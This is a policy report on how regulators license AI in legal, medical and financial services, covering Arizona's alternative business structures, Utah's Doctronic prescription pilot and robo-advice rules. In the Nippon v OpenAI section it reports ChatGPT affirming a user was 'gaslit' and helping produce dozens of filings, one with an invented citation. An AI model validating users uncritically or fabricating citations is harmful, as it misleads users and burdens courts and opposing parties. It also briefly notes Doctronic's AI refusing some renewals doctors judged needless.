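That period hadn't started by September 2026. WSBA's *Applications Received for the Entity Regulation Pilot Project* listed four applicants, all still under review. The first had applied in October 2025, while Garfield's whole application took eight months.

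The delay is unfortunate because Washington most clearly had technology in mind. WSBA says that online companies are already delivering legal services, and it wants to use the pilot to learn how this affects safety, quality and access to legal help. A slow review might be worthwhile if it produced a good way to check AI services, but so far the pilot has no services to study.

### Are clients better or worse off?

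The most serious evidence against Arizona's programme comes from an *Arizona Republic* series by Laura Gersony, summarised in LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). Gersony found that more than a dozen licensed firms had been accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. The accusations included illegal robocalls and a scheme that, according to Alabama prosecutors, "commoditized" car accident victims. Some firms worked more like call centres than law firms, signing up clients across the country and passing most of the legal work to others. At least half of the licensees did business outside Arizona.

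Gersony also found weaknesses in the oversight. Several members of the committee that advises on licences earn money by advising applicants. The court refused no applications in 2024, when the programme had three dedicated staff and some part-time help. Chief Justice Ann Timmer told Gersony that monitoring people all the time was unrealistic, and said, "We don't have the capacity to do that."

Reformers point to the Stanford study, which found "remarkably little evidence of consumer harm" in either state. For Arizona, though, the study relied on published disciplinary orders, which covered only two firms and their compliance lawyers. The researchers described those cases as procedural and oversight issues rather than systematic harm. That seems a bit generous, because one of the firms was put on probation partly for failing to manage clients' cases diligently, which can hurt clients.

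Bell argues that ABS firms draw markedly fewer bar complaints per lawyer than traditional firms. That would strongly support the reformers' case, but Bell gives no figures. Complaints to the State Bar may also miss many out-of-state clients, who might not know that an Arizona regulator is responsible for the firm that called them. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, said she had yet to see any data on whether ABS firms harm clients at a higher rate than other firms do. A low number of disciplinary cases can't settle the question, and neither can a list of bad ABS firms, since traditional firms also attract complaints.

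The Republic found that only two firms had been disciplined, both mildly, and the court tightened its rules after journalists had done much of the investigating. This makes it hard to accept Bell's further claim that enforcement against bad firms shows the system working as designed.

Lawyers' groups worry about independence as well. In a comment that Bell quotes, the State Bar of Arizona told the court that ABS firms carry "inherent risks not present in a traditional law firm". Bloomberg Tax's *Arizona Is Modernizing Law with Alternative Business Structures* describes critics' fears that investors will weaken lawyers' autonomy and the quality of their work. This is a real concern for AI firms, because human checking is likely to be one of their biggest costs. An investor in a firm that sold letters for a few dollars would have a reason to push its lawyers to read fewer of them. But a lawyer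 who owned the whole firm would be tempted in the same way, so banning outside investors wouldn't solve the problem.

The reformers' best argument is that many people get no lawyer. Bell cites a 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid. It found that low-income Americans get little or no help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For many of them, the alternative to an imperfect automated service is to do nothing. JusticeDirect's founder adds that software has high fixed costs, so a firm may need clients in many states before it can offer low prices in any of them.

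That is a good reason to allow cheap services, but it's less clear Arizona is getting them. The Stanford researchers worried that ABS firms were concentrated in personal injury and mass tort work (large groups of similar injury claims). People with strong injury claims can often find a lawyer already, because lawyers commonly take such cases for a share of the winnings. The argument applies much better to a firm like JusticeDirect than to a business that advertises nationally for car accident claims.

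The Arizona Supreme Court responded to the criticism in March 2026 with *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026), which requires that a licence benefit people in Arizona "at least in part". The State Bar considered this test too weak. The committee must also make sure that lawyers in an ABS provide at least some legal services themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) explains that this rule is meant to exclude firms that only make referrals.

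It could also affect some automated firms. LawFairy's software, for example, can assess a visa case without a lawyer, so if the firm applied in Arizona, the committee would have to decide whether any lawyer at the firm was really providing legal services. Garfield would probably have less trouble, at least while its solicitors still check documents.

Other states are divided. The Washington Times reports that California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have restricted their lawyers' dealings with out-of-state ABS firms. Bloomberg Government's *Nonlawyer-Owned Firms Fill Consumer Justice Gaps Left by Big Law* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of an Arizona ABS, says supporters and opponents have introduced competing bills around the country.

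### The "robot lawyer"

Regulators can still act against an unlicensed AI company over its advertising claims. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, finalised an order against the company. According to the FTC (2025), DoNotPay had not tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

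DoNotPay settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

The FTC's order against DoNotPay dealt with advertising, so it didn't decide whether the company had practised law without a licence. DoNotPay could keep selling legal help if it described the service honestly. But the FTC focused on how the software performed compared with a competent human. The SRA has not published that comparison for Garfield.

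### Does ChatGPT practise law?

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has asked a federal court in Illinois to decide whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for the unauthorised practice of law. The case began with Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her the agreement she had signed prevented this.

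Nippon alleges that Dela Torre then uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". It said she had, so she fired her lawyers and used it to write a motion to reopen the case. She then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with its help, according to the complaint as described in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When the court turned her down, she used ChatGPT to start another lawsuit. Kalish counts more than 60 filings across the two cases and says they included an invented citation.

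Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process and practising law without a licence, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, May 2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a useful tool that improves access to justice but can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because OpenAI monitors users' chats.

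Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it gives legal advice. OpenAI's position is less inconsistent than Kalish suggests, because a legal textbook can also help people without intending anything. But a textbook can't read a lawyer's letter, tell the client that the lawyer is wrong and draft a motion for the client's case. If a human stranger, rather than ChatGPT, had done this for Dela Torre, it would look very much like practising law.

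Nippon's case against OpenAI relies only on Illinois's nineteenth-century statute against unlicensed people practising law. The state's 1917 ban on corporations practising law seems a more natural fit for OpenAI. Leaving it out may limit what the case can settle, because if Nippon loses, another company could still try the 1917 law.

The case was still pending in October 2026. Unusually, the plaintiff is the user's opponent, who had to deal with all the filings. Similar lawsuits may follow. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves.

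If Nippon wins, chatbot makers might restrict legal help for everyone, including people who have good claims but can't afford a lawyer. If OpenAI wins because the court decides that software can't practise law, AI companies would have less reason to apply for a licence in Arizona or Washington, since they could offer much of the same help without one.

Legislators may answer part of the question first. When Nippon sued, New York was considering a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue. Such a law would be much less useful against a chatbot that drafted legal motions while saying it wasn't a lawyer than against one that claimed to be a lawyer.

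## How do medical regulators decide whether an AI may treat patients?

Doctors need a licence, as lawyers do, but the drugs and devices used in medicine often need approval too. When a doctor in Utah prescribes a blood pressure pill, the state has licensed the doctor and the pharmacy, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the pill. The FDA also clears medical devices, including some software. England divides the work similarly. The General Medical Council registers doctors, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates drugs and devices, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers organisations that provide care.

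This system assumes that a clinician makes the decisions. The FDA checks that a device works for a stated use and leaves the practice of medicine to doctors, whom medical boards oversee. An AI that decides for itself whether someone should stay on a drug is doing a doctor's job, but a board can't examine it or revoke its license. It may also count as a medical device. US law exempts some software from device regulation if it advises clinicians who can review the basis for its advice, but that exemption makes little sense for software with no clinician to advise.

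Regulators have tried different ways round the problem. The FDA has cleared a few autonomous systems as products, the CQC has registered a company that offers AI physiotherapy, and Utah has temporarily waived its rules so that an AI can renew prescriptions.

### An eye test with no doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Someone at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and if the pictures are good enough, the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in 12 months.

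Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues (2018) described the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes but no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded a separate, more detailed set of images of the same eyes.

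The researchers set the pass marks in advance. The system had to correctly identify more than 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and more than 82.5% of people without it (specificity). Among the 819 people with complete results, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

It therefore missed about one in eight people whose disease was more than mild. This is less serious than it may seem, because many people with diabetes never get the specialist examination, and everyone the system clears is told to return in a year. Michael Abràmoff was not neutral, since he founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but he couldn't change the pass marks after seeing the results, and outside specialists decided the right answers.

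The FDA has since cleared rival systems for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Its list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025, but most help a clinician read a scan or notice a problem.

Diabetic retinopathy suits a trial like this because the software checks for one condition in one kind of picture, and specialists can agree on the diagnosis. The same trial would be harder to run for a system that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, because two good doctors may disagree about whether a patient should have another 90 days of pills or come in for a blood test first.

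### A licensed provider of AI physiotherapy

Flok Health, a Cambridge company, took the provider route. Patients with back pain open its app and have a video appointment with a digital physiotherapist. The software chooses which recorded clip of a human physiotherapist to play next based on the patient's answers. Some NHS services offer the app to their patients.

The CQC registers Flok as a healthcare provider. This is a form of entity regulation, much like Garfield's licence. The CQC looks at whether a provider is well run, has suitable staff, handles complaints and learns from mistakes. Most providers also need a registered manager, a named person who shares legal responsibility for meeting the CQC's standards. The CQC can inspect a provider, restrict what it does or cancel its registration.

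But CQC registration does not establish how accurately the software tells ordinary back pain from a spinal emergency. That is mainly a matter for the device rules, which the MHRA enforces. Both regulators give patients some protection, but neither has to decide whether the whole service is as good as a physiotherapist.

Flok also benefits from working in a lightly restricted field. British law controls who may use the title "physiotherapist" much more tightly than who may suggest exercises for a sore back. Legal advice is similarly open, since anyone in England may give it. Prescribing drugs is closer to a reserved legal activity, because only certain professions may do it. A company that wants its AI to prescribe needs the law changed or suspended.

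### What Utah waived

Utah did suspend it. In 2024 the state's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to waive specific rules temporarily while a company tests its AI. The office is separate from the Utah Supreme Court's sandbox for legal services. The company in this case, Doctronic, already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with human doctors for $39. It proposed that its AI take over routine prescription renewals.

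The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The state announced the pilot in January 2026. The Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, agreed not to enforce several rules:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, so far as it would stop the AI from authorising renewals
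- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient, although Doctronic must log every decision the AI makes
- the rules on professional conduct, for a clinician who is merely the named prescriber on the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient

The last waiver is the most surprising because Utah keeps a person's name on the prescription but promises not to discipline that person for relying on the AI. Garfield's named solicitors, by contrast, answer to the SRA for its work. Utah's protection probably doesn't cover a doctor who reviews a renewal and gets it wrong, since that doctor has done more than put their name on the prescription.

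Utah's approach at least accounts for the limits of what a named prescriber can do. If the pilot reaches its last phase, that doctor will never see most of the renewals, so disciplining them for one bad renewal would be somewhat arbitrary. Instead, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for running the system properly, and injured patients keep their right to sue. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and it has said that the waiver is not an endorsement of the product.

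In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, called redrawing the boundaries between professions his department's "core expertise". Doctors were less sure that a department of commerce should do this.

### Renewing a prescription

Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The list includes treatments for diabetes, depression and high cholesterol, as well as birth control. It also includes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, so a rancher in southern Utah who is about to run out could renew his prescription without traveling two hours to the nearest doctor.

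The rancher creates an account, proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name on the bottle matches the rancher's. It then queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a Utah doctor.

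Otherwise, the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the rancher should have had. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI sends the renewal to the pharmacy, subject to any doctor's review the current phase requires. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

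The AI must also pass a case to a doctor if the case is medically complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing complications. The rancher can ask for a human at any point, and must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals.

The AI relies mostly on what the rancher tells it. Someone whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel fine, so even truthful answers might not reveal the problem. A doctor with the full medical record might notice kidney function declining over the last three blood tests and change the dose.

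The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers this problem. It recommends requiring Doctronic to encourage patients either to let it obtain their records or to have a free video visit, and to ask those who refuse both why. A stricter rule would have barred renewals unless the patient did one or the other.

Their best argument was that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal too. Busy clinics approve renewals without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

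The comparison with pharmacists is limited, because their emergency refill is a stopgap of about 30 days, while Doctronic offers up to 90 days at a time. The officials admitted that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, but argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records would be most useful. That argument is hard to accept, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant according to the same memo, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests.

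### Checking 250 patients and 192 drugs

Doctronic's staged checking resembles Garfield's, except that Utah wrote the stages into a public agreement. Licensed doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, counts the early review among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards". The review is a meaningful safeguard, but 250 patients is a small sample for such a long list of drugs. The agreement sets one total for the whole programme, with no minimum for each drug or class. If each patient renewed one medicine, doctors would review an average of 1.3 renewals per drug before the AI started issuing them itself. In practice, common drugs would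 make up most of the sample, and doctors might not review any renewals for some of the rarer ones.

The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Utah was stricter with its next prescribing pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an agreement rate above 98% on Legion's first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000.

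Doctronic's early results would fail that test, if Utah measured agreement in the same way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months:

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests the AI recommended renewing | 72% |
| Those recommendations that the first doctor accepted | 91% |
| Those that either the first or second doctor accepted | 97% |
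| The AI's refusals that doctors thought appropriate | 69% |

At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first doctor would want more information on about 65 of those renewals, and about 22 would still be in doubt after a second doctor reviewed them. Most of the disagreement over refusals was harmless, because the doctors thought the AI had been too cautious.

The 97% figure is slightly inflated because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first doctor had questioned. That review could clear a questioned renewal, but it couldn't catch mistakes in renewals the first doctor had accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison. It reports that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other.

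Even that doesn't prove the AI is safe. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, a doctor reading its notes might not notice the omission, just as Garfield's reviewer might not learn about the leaking boiler. The American College of Physicians also argued in a letter to the Utah board that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is ready for independent use. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would be more convincing if the evaluators followed up with patients as well as rereading the notes.

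Utah had even less relevant evidence when it approved the pilot. Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. State officials said the results helped them decide to go ahead, according to Medical Economics (2026). But Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and good treatment plans in urgent care are little evidence that an AI will notice when a heart patient should stop taking a pill.

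### The medical board objects

Utah's licensing board for doctors learned of the pilot only after the system was live. In a letter on 20 April, the board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without that judgement may stay on the wrong treatment for "months or years".

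State officials rejected the board members' recommendation the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor still approved each renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also said the 11 members who signed the letter should have made their recommendation in a public meeting.

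The officials had a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, because in April a doctor had to approve every renewal before it could reach a pharmacy. But that answer does not apply to the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

The board was right that the state should have consulted it earlier. The clinicians who reviewed Doctronic's drug list before launch removed several risky medicines but left in flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, the May memo recommended removing it. The memo also proposed that anyone renewing certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state's slides later reported that one drug had come off the list.

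National doctors' groups share the board's worry. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever someone makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight". If "appropriate" means that a doctor has to approve each renewal, the AI will save some time but won't do much for places that have no doctors. If checking a sample is enough, Utah's plan already provides for it.

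Relations have improved since April. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a joint working group with the board, and the state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The slides also raise the idea of licensing an AI much as a state licenses a physician.

### Insurance and the small print

Doctronic told regulators and reporters that it had a malpractice policy explicitly covering its AI. Its agreement with Utah doesn't require one, although the Utah Department of Commerce's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, mentions liability insurance among the resources a company might describe.

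The insurance policy looked less reassuring once officials read Doctronic's terms of service. According to the May memo, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. An insurer pays only what the company owes, so a patient who had accepted these terms might have had little to claim.

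Utah found the problem with the terms about four months after announcing the pilot. The officials proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, and the later slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. The SRA's rules would not have let an English law firm start with terms like the original ones.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts also haven't settled how to judge an AI's mistake, mostly because nobody has brought them a case. A patient suing a human doctor has to prove that the treatment fell below the standard of a competent professional. A court could apply the same standard to Doctronic, but the company might argue that it sold software and that a pharmacist had the last chance to catch the error.

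### Attacks, and the limits of a state waiver

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors disagreed with the AI, the worst cases carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have good evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them later.

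Outside security testers, however, found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The state concluded that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard limits prevented the AI from dispensing controlled drugs. That conclusion is reasonable for typical users, but a system that issues prescriptions will also attract people who try to misuse it. Patients lie to doctors too, but a doctor may become suspicious after a second odd story, and someone who finds a trick that works on software can share it with thousands of others.

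Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal law, which generally requires a prescription to come from a licensed practitioner. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the AI in a newer pilot is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review, and whether anything other than a licensed human may prescribe.

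According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. This lets the experiment continue and Doctronic's AI reach patients without passing a trial comparable to IDx-DR's, though a later FDA could take a different view.

### Where the pilots stand

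After seven months, Doctronic was still in Phase One, with doctors approving every renewal. Either it had seen fewer than 250 patients or the state had extended this full check beyond the agreement's minimum. Officials had said they would not begin Phase Two until the system had shown it was consistently safe.

The plan for Phase Two has also become unclear. Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases. If that report is right, a central safeguard has become much weaker. The AI office's director can amend Doctronic's protocol in writing, so Utah could make such a change without a new agreement.

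The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allows one extension of up to a year. Doctronic needed that extension to keep its waiver into December 2026, and the waiver must still end by October 2027. After that, Utah would have to change the law or find another legal basis for the service.

In September 2026 the state moved on to first prescriptions, launching a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with acne that isn't severe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself for 500 patients while a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

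Nolla's pilot may well be safer than Doctronic's, even though starting a treatment is usually a bigger decision than continuing one and Nolla's doctors check fewer patients in advance. Nolla's AI can only choose from approved treatment plans for one condition, so reviewers should learn more from its 100 patients than from Doctronic's 250, who are spread across 192 drugs. Nolla also worked with the medical board before launch.

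Two more pilots had permission but had not begun by early October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

Mello had warned that people approve one use of AI in healthcare and soon find they have accepted many more. Each of Utah's steps has been fairly cautious, but the state approved the newer pilots before the first had tested what happens when a doctor stops checking the AI's work in advance.

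### What simulated patients can prove

Supporters of these pilots can cite AI systems that now diagnose difficult cases better than doctors do. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports the results of Microsoft's study of its system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The AI and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

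On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, even though the physicians could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These results are impressive because the AI had to decide what to ask and which tests to order, which is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam. The emergency cases matter more for licensing, since few patients have a disease unusual enough to be written up in a medical journal. Given these results, a medical board would struggle to argue that AI is simply worse than doctors at diagnosis.

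But a simulated patient answers the question it is asked. Real patients forget which pills they take or play down how much they drink, and a doctor may notice that someone is short of breath before they mention it. The simulated cases also have a known diagnosis, whereas many people who see a doctor get better without ever being diagnosed. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for people with ordinary headaches. A generalist stuck on a very hard case would normally refer the patient to a specialist, so 36% isn't a good estimate of how the whole health system would perform.

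A regulator would also need to know what happens in the other 17–20% of cases. An AI that flags uncertainty and refers the case to a doctor is much safer than one that is confidently wrong, even if both get the same score.

Exams with invented patients are useful for testing doctors too, but a new doctor who passes still has to spend years treating real patients under supervision. Microsoft's study is good evidence that its AI deserves a trial with real patients. That trial would have to test the whole service, as the IDx-DR researchers did when they had clinic staff take the photographs. It would also have to cover treatment, because an AI that diagnoses correctly might still pick the wrong drug, or fail to notice six months later that the drug had stopped working.

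### Bills and a British commission

A bill in Congress would remove some of the doubt about federal law. David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025, after an earlier version failed to pass. It would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

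That combination would close the gap in Utah's pilots, because the state could no longer rely on its own waiver alone. It would also give companies a reason to run proper trials. But the bill doesn't specify how accurate a prescribing AI must be or who would be responsible for its mistakes, so the FDA and the states would still have to decide. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

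Some states are restricting AI instead. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. A company could therefore be allowed to use AI to renew a patient's antidepressants in Utah but forbidden to offer the same patient AI counselling in Illinois.

In Britain, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to recommend a new framework, with its advice due in 2026. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist who studies medical AI, and its deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, the patient safety commissioner. The commission called for evidence on whether the present rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI systems change after approval, and how companies, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share responsibility.

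The commission can only advise, and better device rules alone would not let an AI renew prescriptions as Doctronic's does. British medicines regulations list the professions that may prescribe, so ministers would have to change the regulations before an AI could renew the rancher's lisinopril without a human prescriber.

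## How do financial regulators authorise automated advice?

Betterment, an American company, began offering customers automated investment advice in 2010, and British firms soon followed. Regulators have mostly treated these services, often called robo-advisers, as the SRA treated Garfield. They license the business and look closely at the people in charge, but they don't approve the software.

Suppose a bus driver has £20,000 saved for a house deposit and expects to need it in three years. A robo-adviser asks him about his income, his other savings, when he will need the money and how he would react if his investments fell by a fifth. The software uses fixed rules to turn his answers into a risk score, then uses the score to choose one of a small set of ready-made portfolios. Because he needs the money soon, he should end up with little or nothing in shares. The software then buys the funds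 and adjusts his holdings as prices move, usually without asking him again.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, reviewed ten automated services in 2018. It found that many had not properly assessed customers' knowledge, goals or ability to bear losses, and that most did not explain their services and fees clearly. The problems were rarely in the calculations, but correct calculations don't make up for missing information. For example, a robo-adviser whose questionnaire omits debts will give bad advice to people with large credit card bills.

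### What a British firm needs

A business that carries on a regulated financial activity in Britain needs the FCA's permission, unless it is exempt. Operating without permission or an exemption is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, the same as for unlicensed litigation. But financial regulation restricts advice much more than legal regulation does. *The Mills Review* (2026), a review of AI in retail finance that Sheldon Mills led for the FCA's board, describes regulated financial advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. A website doesn't need a licence to explain what a bond is, but a company generally needs one to tell the bus driver to put his deposit into a particular bond fund.

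To get permission, a firm must meet the FCA's threshold conditions, and it must go on meeting them afterwards. An ordinary advice firm has to:

- have its head office in the UK, if it is a British company
- be organised so that the FCA can supervise it effectively
- have enough money, staff and skill for what it does
- be fit and proper, which includes having competent and honest managers
- have a business model that suits its activities and takes account of customers' interests

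The last condition could matter a lot for automated advice, because a firm that offered a free robo-adviser and made its money by steering customers into its parent company's funds would have to explain why that was good for the customers. None of the conditions sets an accuracy standard for software.

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, comes closer. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and their communications must help customers make informed decisions. If the robo-adviser put the bus driver's deposit into shares, it could not defend itself just by showing that he had ticked a box accepting the risk. The firm is also supposed to monitor results, so it should notice if many customers with short deadlines are selling at a loss.

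### Naming the person responsible

The FCA also holds individual managers accountable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and expanded to most other financial firms in 2019, the FCA must approve people before they take up certain senior jobs. Each application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person will answer for. A robo-adviser's chief executive might have a statement covering the design, testing and monitoring of the advice software, which would make it hard for her to deny responsibility if the software later failed.

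In a large bank the answer is less obvious, because one executive may buy an AI system, another may run it and a third may be responsible for the customers it advises. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms did not need a new senior manager just for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the person who holds the chief operations function (SMF24), since that person normally runs a firm's technology. Smaller advice firms usually don't have to fill that post, so attention is more likely to fall on their chief executive.

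The named manager is not automatically liable when the software goes wrong. To hold her responsible for the firm's breach, the FCA has to prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement
2. she was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach happened
3. she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it

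Parliament originally legislated to make senior bankers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. It removed that requirement in May 2016, two months after the regime started, so the regulator must now prove that they did not take such steps.

Suppose an update made the robo-adviser read "3 years" as "30 years", so it put 4,000 customers' house deposits into shares. The FCA would have little trouble proving the first two points. The third would depend on what the chief executive had done. If she had required tests before every update and stopped the service when complaints arrived, the firm would still owe its customers compensation, but she would probably escape punishment. If she had cut the testing budget to launch sooner, she could face a fine or a ban from the industry.

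This test is fairer than punishing a manager for every error, and it resembles how the SRA assesses solicitors' supervision of work they delegate. But it only works if people broadly agree on what a reasonable manager does. They mostly do when the system is a questionnaire with fixed rules, which a firm can test with thousands of invented customers, but they agree much less when it is an LLM.

### Australia asks for someone who understands the algorithm

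Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), dealt with the software more directly in its 2016 Regulatory Guide 255 (RG 255), which explains how existing law applies to digital advice. A firm needs an ordinary financial services licence and at least one responsible manager who meets the training and competence standards for advisers.

ASIC also expects the firm to have at least one person who understands the rationale, risks and rules behind its algorithms. Someone suitably qualified has to review the advice regularly, in practice by checking a sample. ASIC does not approve the algorithm itself, but the firm should document how the algorithm works, test it before and after launch, control who can change it, and be ready to suspend the service if it finds an error.

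In the bus driver's case, the person who understood the algorithm should know that the time limit was supposed to override the driver's appetite for risk. The reviewer might then notice that someone saving for only three years had a portfolio full of shares. A sensible regulator would want both Britain's regime, which would identify the executive to question after the mistake, and Australia's guidance, which gives a firm more specific ways to catch it.

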